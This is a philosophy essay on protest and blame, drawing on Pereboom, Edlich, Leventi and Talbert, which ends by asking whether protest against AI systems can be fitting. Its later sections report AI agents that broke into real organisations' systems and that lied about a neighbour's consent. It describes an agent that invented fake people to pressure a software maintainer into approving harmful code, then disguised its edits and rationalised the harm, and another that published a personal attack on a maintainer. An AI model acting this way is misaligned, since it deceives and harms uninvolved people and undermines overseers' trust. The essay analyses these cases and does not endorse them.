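Derk Pereboom has more general reasons for separating protest from what people usually mean by blame. *The Victim's Perspective* (Leventi 2025) describes his view that factors beyond our control, such as genes, environment and luck, ultimately shape what we do. He infers that nobody is morally responsible in the "basic desert" sense, which would justify blaming or punishing a person purely for its own sake. This agrees with Strawson's pessimists. But he thinks we can still admonish people, encourage them to do better and protest against what they do, in order to protect others, reform wrongdoers and reconcile them with their victims.

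If Pereboom is right that no one deserves blame, a psychopathic Martin doesn't deserve to suffer for the leak, but neither would a colleague who fully understood what he was doing to Ruth. Moral competence would therefore not determine who deserves blame. It would still affect what protest could achieve, since the colleague might be sorry and change his ways.

Pereboom is willing to call this kind of protest blame, as long as nobody thinks the wrongdoer basically deserves it. So his disagreement with Smith is smaller than it appears. The more important difficulty is that he justifies protest by the good it does. If Ruth's protest couldn't protect anyone, reform Martin or restore their friendship, it isn't clear on this view why she should protest.

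Pereboom could answer that protest has to meet two separate standards. It has to be accurate, which it is if Martin wronged Ruth, whatever its effects. It needs good effects only to justify what it imposes on Martin, such as a public rebuke. If Ruth privately rejects what the leak implied about her, she imposes very little on him, and it would be strange to demand that she first show some benefit. This answer separates whether protest is fitting from whether it is useful, but it makes the basic case for protest depend more on the wrong and less on the future than Pereboom's emphasis suggests.

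### Objectionable conduct

We can accept that people deserve blame and still allow for protest without it. Edlich (2025), in *The Scope of Moral Protest*, argues that we can protest against objectionable conduct without assessing whether the person responsible is blameworthy.

Edlich begins with what he calls atypical offenders, who act out of ill will but aren't aware of doing wrong and couldn't have been expected to avoid it. Bill, who sincerely thinks that his own interests justify lying to his wife, would be an example if his upbringing left him no way of knowing better. Edlich points out that we have conflicting reactions to such people. We want to blame Bill because he treated his wife with disregard, but we also want to withhold blame because he couldn't have been expected to know he was doing wrong. Talbert defends the first reaction, and Rosen and Levy defend the second. Edlich thinks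 we can do justice to both if we distinguish what Bill did from Bill himself.

On Edlich's account, protest consists of objections and demands for redress. To object is to take a stance by expressing, and committing oneself to, the view that the conduct was objectionable. If Ruth objects to the leak, she can't consistently be indifferent when Martin does the same thing to somebody else, or do it herself later. Blame, by contrast, is an appraisal of the wrongdoer. Edlich understands it as a response that puts the blamer in conflict with the wrongdoer because of what he did.

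The idea of a stance is meant to improve on two accounts that Edlich finds among protest theorists. On one, a protester rejects a claim implicit in the wrong, and on the other, she communicates her own moral views. Both accounts have trouble distinguishing protest from disagreement, since people often reject claims and share their moral views without protesting against anything. Someone who takes a stance commits herself to treating a particular piece of conduct as something nobody should have to put up with, which people who merely disagree usually don't do. Taking such a stance also doesn't require an answer from the person whose conduct it concerns.

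Edlich needs to explain what makes conduct objectionable, if not the blameworthiness of the person who did it. He thinks an attitude or an action is objectionable if people can criticise it on relevant grounds, and he explicitly rejects the view that its content or the judgments it is based on make it objectionable. Nor does objectionable conduct seem to require the breach of an obligation. If Martin had kept Ruth's secret but quietly gloated over her illness, she would still have something to object to, though it isn't obvious that he would have breached any obligation to her.

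A hospital example shows how these answers can differ. One doctor in a crowded emergency department concludes that a patient's pain is no reason to see her next, because other people will die without immediate help. A second doctor reaches the same conclusion because he is about to go on his break. Described this way, the two judgments are the same, but only the second is open to criticism. Someone who thinks a judgment is objectionable because of its content could reply that the full judgments differ, since only the second doctor puts his break before the patient. That reply is reasonable, so the example doesn't refute the content view. But the example does show that we have to look at someone's reasons before we know whether to object.

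We can criticise a person's grounds whether or not he could follow the criticism. A reader can criticise the argument of a philosopher who died in 1650, and Ruth can criticise Martin's reasons for treating her as he did even if he will never see what is wrong with them. Objectionability in this sense doesn't depend on moral competence, but it does seem to require that there were grounds to criticise. That rules out the weather and probably most animals, but the conduct of machines is a harder case.

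The distinction between objectionable conduct and blameworthy people also fits ordinary thinking about excuses. *What Is an Excuse* (2018) contrasts a greedy wife who kills her husband with a battered wife who kills hers, and notes that the greedy wife seems more to blame. It links this difference partly to who is in a position to blame, since morally objectionable relations between men and women helped make the abuse possible. Someone can blame the battered wife very little and still think that killing is just as serious when she does it.

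Strawson described a choice between seeing a wrongdoer as someone to whom we address demands and seeing him as someone to manage. Edlich adds a third possibility, a "critical stance" in which we treat conduct as morally significant without making the person a target of blame. This seems true to life. Leventi reports that the philosopher Hanna Pickard, drawing on her clinical work with people who have personality disorders, recommends "detached concern". A therapist who takes this attitude neither blames a patient nor just manages him. She can tell him without hostility that what he said to another patient was unacceptable, and expect him to put it right.

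Talbert could object that Edlich has split a single response in two. If Martin's act is objectionable because it expressed disregard for Ruth, the disregard is Martin's, and anyone who objects to it is already saying something unfavourable about him. Edlich can grant this, because the therapist has also said something unfavourable about her patient without turning against him. They then disagree about whether Martin's disregard is enough to make turning against him fitting. Talbert thinks it is, because the disregard explains all of Ruth's resentment. Edlich thinks that the disregard calls for an objection, but that resenting the person needs something more. Given this distinction, Talbert at least has to argue for the step from objection to resentment, and can't rely on the fact that silence would be the wrong response to what Martin did.

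### Do victims need blame?

Talbert also argues that if we refuse to blame people who act with ill will, we fail to support the people they hurt. Edlich calls this the Victim Objection. He replies that protest can give victims what they need, and he also tries to show that the argument leads to absurd conclusions.

His first answer plausibly covers much of what victims need. After Paul's insult, Anna needed somebody at the meeting to say that it was uncalled for, and perhaps to insist that she get a fair hearing next time. Her colleagues could have made that objection and that demand for redress without deciding whether Paul could have known better. They could perhaps have done so more readily, since they would have been accusing a senior partner only of making the remark.

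But Edlich had earlier emphasised the value of other people's *blame* in *What About the Victim* (2022). Discussing the public response to the sexual assault of Chanel Miller, he argued that third parties who blame the offender contradict what the wrong expresses, and that this support matters to victims. He even thought that the importance of this support can give people standing to blame when too few others have responded. If blame from strangers matters this much, it seems odd that victims can do without it.

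The two positions are compatible if the victim is helped by others contradicting the message, since protest without blame can do this too. But withholding blame can itself send a message. If an offender clearly knew what he was doing and the people around the victim condemn only "what happened", she may reasonably think that they are protecting him. Blame is fitting in such a case, so Edlich's view doesn't require them to withhold it. If instead everyone accepts that the offender had no idea he was doing wrong, they can explain to the victim why they don't blame him, which may disappoint her without letting her down.

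A victim's needs depend little on the wrongdoer, which offers a way to turn Talbert's argument around. Suppose a husband breaks his wife's arm in the night, and doctors later establish that he was asleep. Until she learns this, her need for other people to blame him may be as great as if he had attacked her on purpose, but it doesn't make him blameworthy. Talbert limits his argument to wrongs that involve ill will, so he isn't committed to blaming the sleeper. Still, the example suggests that ill will, rather than the victim's need, supports the blame. If so, Edlich can defeat the argument from victims without weakening Talbert's main argument, which is about what the act expresses.

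Some philosophers think that protest without anger would leave out something valuable. In *A Defense of Angry Blame*, Radke (2019) defends "authority-focused resentment", which she thinks is apt and uniquely valuable when people's standing as equals is under threat. Protest theorists think protest matters most in those same situations. A calm objection from someone low in the office hierarchy can easily sound like a request, while anger makes it plain that she isn't asking for a favour. But the woman at the lunch counter didn't seem to be asking for a favour either. Anger is probably one good way to insist on equal standing, but it seems unlikely to be the only one.

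### People who cannot leave

Much of the philosophy of blame assumes that a victim can keep her distance from the wrongdoer afterwards. Ruth can stop having lunch with Martin, but many people have to go on living or working with someone who wrongs them repeatedly. Leventi is mainly interested in such people, and in harms that are part of a pattern. She points out that being insulted once on the way to work is very different from being insulted every day at school, and that abstract examples of one person harming another tend to hide the difference.

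A daughter with a sexist father may not be able to move out, or may not want to lose the rest of her family. If she blames him openly every time he belittles her, home may become unbearable, or he may retaliate. If she says nothing, she may seem to accept how he treats her. Leventi thinks protest gives the daughter another choice. Leventi takes from Hieronymi the idea that protest concerns the act and not the person. But she thinks Hieronymi's version doesn't give priority to what vulnerable people need, and that we should treat protest as a response separate from blame. Leventi explains in *Protesting Disengagement* (2024) that a victim can protest by discussing what happened with a third party, without engaging with the wrongdoer. So the daughter can tell her aunt that her father had no right to speak to her like that, and still keep living with him.

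This is a kind of moral disengagement, because she no longer tries to get her father to see that his remarks are wrong. She hasn't given in, since she still thinks they are wrong and says so to someone. She also isn't just venting, at least if she means what she says as an objection. If her aunt says he has always been like that, she could answer that this doesn't make it acceptable. Leventi adds that protest can help people deal with wrongdoers whose moral capacities are impaired, though this isn't her main concern.

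Such an account could easily be misused. Relatives who want to avoid conflict often press victims to be moderate, and a philosopher who recommends a less extreme response may give them a respectable reason to do so. Leventi is aware of this risk and presents protest as an addition to blame, not a replacement for it. She thinks that victims should be encouraged to blame if they want to, and that well-meaning relatives should stop advising them against it. She also suggests that a moderate response can be a privilege. The theft of a wallet may be a minor nuisance to someone with money in the bank, but it is devastating to someone who needed the cash to feed her family, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to be as calm.

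Leventi goes further than Edlich by holding that victims may blame people who have an excuse or an exemption. On her view, the wrongdoer's connection to the act that harmed the victim is enough. Otherwise, she says, we treat fairness to the perpetrator as more important than the victim's experience of being hurt. This is a good reason not to scold a victim for blaming someone who turns out to have an excuse, but a weaker reason to think her blame is correct, since being hurt by someone doesn't establish what he thought of you or whether he could have known better.

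Leventi has a better argument available. She distinguishes wrongfulness, which involves the agent's fault, from wrongness, which depends only on whether the act was impermissible, and argues that duties to make amends arise from wrongness. If that is right, someone who isn't at fault may still owe his victim an acknowledgement, an apology or compensation. The daughter can then demand that her father stop and take back what he said, without showing that a man with his upbringing could have learned to think differently. Leventi accepts that victims may rightly make such demands without blaming anyone, so her distinction supports protest without blame better than it supports blaming people who have an excuse.

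A wrongdoer may be unable to carry out some of these duties. If the father can't understand that he did anything wrong, he can't sincerely acknowledge it, although he could pay for something he broke. Leventi thinks that other people or institutions can sometimes provide compensation and recognition instead, but that this shouldn't become the norm, because it would let perpetrators escape their duties and may feel hollow to victims. The aunt can tell the daughter that she was wronged, but an apology on the father's behalf wouldn't be worth much.

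### One remark at Sunday lunch

Helen goes to her parents' house every Sunday because her mother is ill and nobody else can do the shopping. Over lunch her father, Arthur, tells Helen's two children that their mother's job is just a hobby, and that it's lucky their dad pays the bills. Helen is a surveyor and earns more than her husband. Arthur had a stroke last year and has sometimes been confused since. Helen, her sister Joan and her brother Tom all hear the remark.

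Joan blames Arthur. She thinks he made the remark because he has a low opinion of what Helen does, and that he has no excuse after forty years of hearing his daughters object. She is cold to him all afternoon and thinks he owes Helen an apology. If his upbringing had left him unable to see anything wrong with the remark, many philosophers would say her blame was unfitting, though Talbert would say it was fitting because he meant what he said.

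Helen protests by telling her father, in front of the children, that her work is not a hobby and that he is not to talk about her to them in that way. Then she passes him the potatoes. She stopped wondering years ago whether he could have turned out differently, and she doesn't need to know that to object. But her protest commits her, so she can't very well laugh if he says the same about Joan next week, and she may have to stop bringing the children if he repeats it to them. She would have been wrong to protest if Arthur had only been imitating his own father to make fun of him.

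Tom thinks the stroke is to blame, in the way faulty brakes can be to blame for a crash. The doctors warned the family that Arthur might say things that had nothing to do with what he thought. Tom is sorry that Helen had to hear Arthur's remark, takes the children out to the garden, and makes a note to mention it at the next appointment. He sees the remark as a misfortune, as if Arthur had lost his balance and knocked a glass of wine over her. Tom is mistaken if Arthur had been saying the same thing for years before the stroke.

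Joan and Helen agree that the remark showed what Arthur thinks of Helen's work, but they disagree about whether to hold it against him. Tom disagrees with both about what happened. If he is right, Helen had nothing to protest against, however much the remark hurt. She would still have a good reason to tell the children that her job isn't a hobby, because they heard the remark and might believe it. But she would be correcting a falsehood rather than objecting to something her father had done to her.

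## Whether protest against an AI system's conduct can be fitting

Many people see the harms that AI systems cause as Tom sees Arthur's remark, as misfortunes and not as wrongs. But if protest needs no reply, as Talbert argues, it is tempting to apply that conclusion to machines:

1. Protest against someone's conduct can be fitting even if the target could never understand or answer it.
2. When an AI system treats a person badly, the only thing it lacks as a target of protest is the ability to understand and answer. *(Almost everything depends on this premise.)*
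3. Therefore, protest against an AI system that treats a person badly can be fitting.

Under premise 1, a missing reply is no obstacle to protest, but this isn't enough to make something a suitable target. A branch that falls on your car can't reply either, and you would be confused if you protested against it. So the argument also depends on premise 2, the assumption that an AI system has everything else that protest requires.

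Premise 2 is also odd because current language models are very good at answering. If you tell one that it has wronged you, it will usually admit the fault, explain itself and apologise. A psychopathic Martin clearly makes judgments about what is worth doing, but he can't see what he would be apologising for. A language model apologises readily, but people doubt whether there are any judgments behind the apology. The two cases may be nearly opposites, so Talbert's argument about psychopaths doesn't automatically apply to language models.

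### Four conditions

In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Edmund Flanigan argues that every protest, from a march to a slammed door, is a way of saying no. The White Rose group distributed anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942, and the Nazis killed its members for it. Flanigan thinks their protest was worthwhile even though it didn't end the oppression, because it registered dissent. He calls protest an interpersonal demand, as a defender of the communication argument might, but he adds that someone can say no, and so imply that others should change, without chiefly trying to make them change.

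On Flanigan's view, a fitting protest targets those responsible, isn't excessive, and is an adequate response to the wrong. Ordinary protest would not have been adequate, for example, when the residents of the Warsaw ghetto realised in 1943 that the Nazis meant to kill them all, and he thinks they were right to fight even without hope of success.

If we combine this with Hieronymi's idea of an implied claim, protest is fitting when:

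- someone has suffered a real wrong, and not just a harm or an imagined slight;
- the conduct implied that people may treat the victim in this way;
- the protest targets whoever made that claim; and
- its force is in proportion to the wrong, neither excessive nor feeble.

The condition about the target avoids the word "responsible" because it is ambiguous. If it meant "open to blame", the condition would rule out machines before anyone had examined them, and if it meant "the cause", the condition would include the branch. None of the conditions depends on whether the protest will do any good. Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges discuss the separate question of what blaming AI systems might be good for.

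### Six ways to lose a greenhouse

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) asks us to suppose that Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did anything wrong depends partly on whether he is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. We can add a similar case in which Omar arrives at his allotment and finds his greenhouse in pieces.

If a falling branch destroys a man's greenhouse, nobody has wronged him. He may swear at the branch, but he would feel foolish if he realized he meant it. If the council had ignored three letters about the tree, he could protest against that, because the council would have treated his safety as not worth a visit.

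Perhaps a parked van rolled down the hill because its brakes failed. The insurer will blame the brakes, and Omar can agree without thinking that the brakes had any view of him. Any protest should be directed at the owner, if she knew about the fault and put off the repair.

A dog is a harder case. It knocked the frame over while chasing a cat, and it may have known that its owner doesn't allow it in there. But it didn't consider Omar's interest in his tomatoes and dismiss it. Omar can shout at the dog to get it out, then complain to the owner, who let it run loose among other people's plots.

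A toddler who threw stones at the glass because he liked the noise is a borderline case. His mother will probably say, "We don't break other people's things", mainly to teach him, though it sounds like a protest. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, observes that we punish small children because it helps their moral development, not because we think they deserve it.

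Suppose a building company drove a digger through Omar's plot because compensating him would cost less than going round it. No director needs to dislike him, and the company has no feelings. But under its procedure for weighing considerations, his right to his own plot counted only as an expense. He has suffered a real wrong with a clear implied claim, and the company is a suitable target for protest. This matters for AI because it suggests that an implied claim doesn't require feelings. It doesn't show that a claim can exist without any minds, however, since people carried out the procedure.

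Finally, suppose the company gave an AI agent the job of getting the neighbouring site cleared by Friday. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using email and other tools, without a person approving each step. The contractor wouldn't cross Omar's plot without his permission, and Omar refused by email. Without anyone at the company knowing, the agent then told the contractor that Omar had agreed.

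If an employee had sent that message, everyone would see it as implying that Omar's refusal doesn't matter when there is a deadline. The agent's message had the same words and effect, and it makes sense only as a way of getting around his refusal. But to know whether it also implied that his refusal doesn't matter, we need to know more about how the agent came to send it.

### Blaming something as a cause

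Omar can certainly blame the agent in one sense. In *Causal Blame*, Chislenko calls attributing an unfortunate event to its cause "causal blame," as when a headline blamed algae for turning an Olympic diving pool green. People can be blamed this way too. In one of his examples, a forensic expert blames the brakes for a crash, and her supervisor blames the driver for braking late. An office worker angrily says she blames the driver too. The supervisor may be entirely impersonal, while the office worker may not know whether she resents the driver or is just annoyed with the expert.

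When someone says "I blame the AI", we learn very little about what they think it is. They might be accusing it of wrongdoing, or they might be reporting a fault, as an engineer would.

Chislenko, in *Blame as Attention*, goes further and argues that all blame is attention to something as a source of badness. Its targets range from hurricanes and brakes through algae and cats to people of varying mental capacities, and he finds no obvious place to draw a line. Someone who wants to protest against machines might infer that if blame can extend from people to brakes, protest can extend to AI agents.

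Anything can be a cause, but only some causes imply anything about their victims. The brakes caused the crash as fully as a malicious driver would have, but they implied nothing about the victims. Chislenko gives us reason to expect borderline cases, though, and the AI agent might well be one.

### Whether an AI agent acts on judgments about reasons

For Talbert, protest requires that the target acted on judgments about what gives it a reason to act. Christian List, who has compared AI systems with companies and other groups, uses a less demanding idea of agency. An agent in his minimal sense represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to achieve them. The company's AI agent seems to meet this definition, since it had a goal, kept track of who had agreed to what, and changed its approach when Omar refused.

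But the dog is also a minimal agent, so minimal agency can't be enough for an implied claim. List requires more for moral responsibility, including the capacity to make moral judgments. That requirement would exclude psychopaths, whom Talbert wants to include. Talbert's condition therefore falls between minimal agency and List's standard for moral responsibility.

Tollon thinks that machines can't meet even Talbert's condition. He goes through the three kinds of responsibility that Shoemaker distinguishes and finds that existing AI systems have none of them:

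- An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what he cares about. Machines care about nothing, and any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them.
- Someone is answerable if we can assess his judgment. A machine offers only technical explanations of its output, and people have to decide whether these justify anything.
- Someone is accountable if he can show good or poor regard for others by how he weighs their interests. Machines don't weigh interests, and they can't appreciate that they have done wrong.

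Tollon concludes that we should take Strawson's objective attitude to AI systems. If your phone fails as you are about to buy shoes, you may be angry that it has frustrated your plans, but it would be absurd to want revenge on it.

Some of Tollon's case won't persuade a protest theorist. His point that a machine can't appreciate its wrongdoing also appears in the communication argument, and Talbert has an answer to it. His point that a machine's values came from somewhere else isn't decisive, because the same is true of Bill, and Talbert still blames Bill for his lie. Tollon's more serious point is that machines have no judgments of their own and weigh nobody's interests. If so, they make no claims about anyone. But he was writing about the systems of 2022, and an agent that works for hours and keeps trying different ways around a refusal at least appears to weigh some things against others.

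Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that we can hold machines responsible. He focuses less on what machines are than on how people hold all sorts of things responsible. We fine companies, for example, even though a company is unlikely to respond in the right way. Tollon also describes Tigard's idea of "technological answerability", a system's capacity to recognise that people want an answer and to give one. A streaming service with this capacity could tell you why it recommended a programme.

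Omar might be glad of such an answer if he wanted to know why the digger came. But Tigard admits that his ways of holding machines responsible fall short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to people, and that some readers will find an approach based on consequences unsatisfying. Those readers have a point if the question is whether resentment is fitting, because a machine could explain its output helpfully without having made any judgment about anyone. Tigard gives us reasons to treat machines in some of the ways we treat responsible people, but Tollon could still be right about what machines are.

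Elizabeth Cargile Williams wrote *Rage Against the Machine*, a post on the Blog of the APA, about an early version of ChatGPT. She thinks such systems express patterns of valuing that communicate good will, ill will or indifference, "even if none of the three is actually there". She suggests that we can appraise them from a stance between Strawson's participant and objective stances, without treating them as fully responsible. To be fully responsible, she thinks, a machine would have to reason with us and help to shape our moral norms.

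A protest theorist can reject the last requirement, because a psychopath wouldn't meet it either. Williams's first idea looks more promising, but it would also make it fitting to protest against a parrot. A parrot that has learned to say "nobody likes you" also communicates ill will it doesn't have, but a visitor upset by it should complain to whoever taught it.

Semler's view is less favourable to current machines but more open about future ones. She distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from agents that are also responsible for what they do. If Omar's AI agent could act wrongly without being responsible, it could have wronged him, and he could object to the wrong without blaming the agent, much as Edlich recommends for objectionable conduct. Semler also argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, so the lack of it wouldn't rule machines out.

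But she thinks that existing systems, including language models, aren't agents of either kind, because acting intentionally requires mental states and they have none. She argues that they have none on either of two views of what mental states are. On the first view, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to make sense of what it does. On the second, it needs internal states that represent the world in the right way. She submitted her thesis in January 2025, and on the first view, at least, the answer could change as the behaviour of these systems changes.

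Researchers can now examine that behaviour by changing the information a model has and seeing whether it acts differently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in 2026 after several of them had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. We would expect roughly this result if it treated the lack of permission as a reason to stop.

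Another model, Mythos 5, behaved differently. Changes that made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm to real people had no meaningful effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a person did this, we would say that he didn't much care whether he hurt anyone. It is less clear what to say about the model. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

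These results are better evidence of judgments about reasons than anything available to Tollon, though they have little bearing on Semler's second view. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal states gave only weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it sounded. So premise 2 may be true of some AI systems, but nobody yet has enough evidence to assert it.

### The developer's claim

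People who doubt that machines judge anything often add that we should protest against whoever is behind them. Sometimes this is obviously right. Williams describes a supermarket checkout that keeps locking her out until an attendant confirms that she hasn't stolen anything, and she is incensed that it questions her character. But the machine fairly directly reflects the company's interest in preventing theft, even at its customers' expense, so if the suspicion insults her, the company is insulting her. She thinks ChatGPT is different because its creators' inputs don't directly determine its output.

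Omar's case is more like the ChatGPT case. The building company wanted a clear site by Friday, and as far as we know it would have been appalled by the lie. So we can't simply attribute to the company the claim that an employee would have made by sending the message. But the company may have made a different claim. If it let the agent deal with the neighbours unsupervised because nobody wanted to spend an hour reading its emails, it treated Omar's plot as something it could reasonably put at risk to save an hour. Omar can protest against that without settling what goes on inside the agent, and he could have done so even if the agent had behaved perfectly and he had only learned of the risk.

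The same applies to the developer. If it sold an agent knowing that the agent tended to deceive people who got in the way of a task, it implied that those people didn't matter much. But a developer, like Talbert's forgetful parents, may care about people and still fail them, for instance by testing for exactly this problem and missing it.

If both companies had been careful, and the agent makes no claims about anyone, Omar would have no one to protest against. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no one can justifiably be held responsible for it. Tollon denies that AI undermines our practice of holding people responsible, but he accepts that it can leave people angry with no fitting target. The company should still pay for the greenhouse, as it would if its driver had skidded into the building through no fault of their own.

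The agent may have made a claim of its own even if the developer also made one. When a firm carelessly hires a liar, the firm implies one thing about its customers and the liar implies another. If we already accept something like Tollon's view of machines, we can conclude that the developer's claim is the only one. Anyone unsure about that view can still be confident that a careless developer has made a claim.

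### The maintainer's complaint

A real case from July 2026 is harder than Omar's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether AI agents could solve a difficult security exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source software project. The code needed approval from one of the project's maintainers. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people online, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

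AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But an attempt to deceive someone can wrong him even if he sees through it, and the maintainer presumably thought dishonest people were trying to use him. Tollon imagines bystanders who are angry with the driver of a car that has hit someone, until they learn there was no driver. The maintainer would be in a similar position once he learned that his correspondents didn't exist. He could then protest against AISI, Anthropic or the agent.

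AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off some of the model's safety filters. It hadn't told them not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. In some runs it had also set up the task incorrectly, so there seemed to be no permitted way to solve it. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. In several cases, it says, only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding.

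The maintainer can reasonably object to having been that safeguard. Nobody asked him whether he would take part in a test, and the arrangement implied that AISI could rely on a stranger's alertness for free. That claim meets all the conditions. But AISI seems to have been careless rather than contemptuous, so it would be excessive to treat its staff as if they had set out to trick him. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, arranged for the users the model had contacted to be told, and published what it had got wrong.

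His complaint against Anthropic is less direct, since AISI chose the conditions of the test. He could still object that Anthropic had produced a model that would do this to him without being told to. Anthropic concedes, in writing about its own incidents, that its tests before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. How strongly he should protest depends on how far Anthropic ought to have foreseen the problem.

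AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the agent thought the maintainer was a made-up character, it had something like an excuse of ignorance, which Talbert would accept from a person.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this excuse for AISI by recreating the situation in a simulation and gradually adding information that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked, that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside its task. But after all sixteen additions it still went ahead in every run they observed. It often justified this badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because his project contained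 a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers' projects contain one too. All the justifications that the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the convenient conclusion that he wasn't real.

The researchers suggest that this was "motivated reasoning". If a person had behaved like this, we would say that he knew what he was doing and rationalized it. The rationalization wouldn't excuse him, and it might make things worse by showing how little it took for him to disregard the victim. On that reading, the agent treated the maintainer's interests as no reason to stop, and protest against it is fitting.

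But the researchers also suggest a less personal explanation. The model's training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. In that case its statement about harm and its decision to go ahead may come from two separately trained patterns of behaviour, and there may be no single judgment we can call the model's own. People are inconsistent too, but we can usually find out where a person stands from what he later defends or regrets, and from how he treats others. In many runs the models went ahead without mentioning harm to real people, which fits either explanation.

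The maintainer doesn't have to wait for an answer before he protests. When we are unsure whether someone meant an insult, we sometimes say, "If you meant that, you had no right to." The maintainer could protest against the agent in the same conditional way. He would reject the claim that people may use him like this, without assuming that the agent made it. His protests against AISI and Anthropic don't need to be conditional.

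Another maintainer had less reason to worry about what an agent meant. He rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone could read the attack and believe it, so he had good reason to contradict it even if nothing in the agent had judged him, as Helen did with Arthur's remark. If people repeated its claims, he could protest against those people in the ordinary way.

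### An apology from the model

Suppose Mythos 5 now writes the first maintainer an excellent apology, which describes exactly what it did, makes no excuses, and says that he deserved honesty. On Hieronymi's account, an apology removes the threat because the wrongdoer takes back the claim. If the agent never made a claim, it has nothing to take back, however good the apology is.

If it did apologise, we might wonder whether the right party was apologising. AISI stopped the run that invented the fake people, and a new run would have only the records of what happened. A sincere apology may still be possible. A man can sincerely apologise for what he did when drunk, even if he has to ask his friends what he did, because he is still the person who did it. A new run of the same model has at least the same training as the run that was stopped.

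The more serious difficulty is that the model's words are a poor guide to what it will do. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, after someone exposed the harmful code, the agent publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while replacing the code with another harmful version. The maintainer has therefore already received one plausible explanation from it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model would say an attack was harmful and carry one out anyway. Anthropic found that it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

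People also apologise insincerely, and Hieronymi doesn't require the victim to trust the wrongdoer afterwards. But the victim needs some reason to think that the wrongdoer no longer stands by what he did. With the model, the best reason would be a change in how it behaves when deception would help it. Anthropic reports that in a reconstruction of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did such things about 30 per cent of the time. If Anthropic's training caused that improvement, it looks more like the developer making amends than the model repenting.

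The maintainer might still find the model's apology useful if he could learn from it accurately which accounts were fake and what else the agent had tried. He would get that much from Tigard's technological answerability. But Tollon warns that companies could use answers that satisfy people to gloss over ethical problems in how they design their systems. If AISI or Anthropic had responded to the maintainer's complaint only by having the model apologise, he would have had a new reason to protest, because they owed him an acknowledgement themselves.

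## What protest aimed at an AI system achieves and what it risks

The maintainer may never find out whether Mythos 5 made any judgment about him, so he may never know whether his protest against it was fitting. The protest might still do some good. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges 2024) argues that blaming AI systems does enough good to give us a reason to do it, even if no machine is ever blameworthy. If this is right, protest against a machine may be worthwhile even when it isn't fitting. It might also do harm, most obviously by drawing attention away from the people who built or used the machine.

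### What blame is good for

Their argument goes like this:

1. Our practice of blaming people has several valuable functions.
2. If enough of these functions survive when we blame a new kind of target, we have some reason to blame targets of that kind.
3. Enough of them survive when we blame AI systems.
4. Therefore, we have some reason to blame AI systems.

A reason of this sort, called *pro tanto*, counts in favour of doing something, but other reasons may outweigh it. In this argument, a "function" is only a good effect that blame has. Macnamara used the word for an effect that explains why a thing exists, and it is much harder to show that blame has a function in that sense. So the first two premises are modest, and the argument depends mostly on the third.

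Blame can change how its target behaves, and that could work with a machine that learned from people's blame or whose engineers adjusted it after reading complaints. A machine might even respond better than a person, since it needn't blame you back or give in to weakness and repeat what it had learned not to do. Altehenger and Menges set aside the view that blame serves to give the guilty what they deserve, because they don't think it is good in itself for guilty people to suffer, and they doubt that blame could make a machine suffer anyway.

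Blame also helps people manage their relationships. Altehenger and Menges imagine a household that replaces its butler with an AI system. The system is supposed to put the staff plan first, but it hunts for bargains online instead, and the staff quarrel. The owners stop relying on it and order a new one. On Scanlon's view, their response could count as blame. But people also stop relying on a bad dishwasher without protesting against anything, so a protest theorist shouldn't give this function much weight.

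The remaining functions work mainly through people other than the target. We can discuss what slaveholders did, and learn from the discussion, even though the slaveholders can't explain themselves. If a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else, a diner who objects shows the other diners what she stands for and shows the neglected customers that she is on their side. Altehenger and Menges follow Talbert and Smith in holding that protest, too, can serve its purpose among protesters, fellow sufferers and the wider community, even if the machine doesn't understand it.

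### The car that puts speed first

Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. They think it makes complete sense for pedestrians to protest the car's conduct. By protesting, pedestrians show themselves and the people around them that their safety matters, even if the car can't understand the protest and won't drive any better afterwards.

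The example is appealing because the car's priorities are clearly objectionable, but it matters how the car got them. Suppose the engineers gave journey time a lot of weight because customers had complained about slow rides. Then the company has implied that pedestrians' lives are worth risking for a faster trip. Pedestrians can protest against the company, and it is hard to see what protesting against the car as well would add.

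Now suppose the car learned to drive from recordings of human drivers, and nobody at the company realised that it would push its way through crossings. Nobody chose these priorities, so the car seems to be the only thing left to protest against. But a pedestrian who calls the car's priorities unacceptable could be demanding that the company and the authorities keep such cars off the road. That demand is justified whatever goes on inside the car. She could instead mean that the car itself places little value on her life, which is true only if the car makes the kind of judgment that an implied claim requires.

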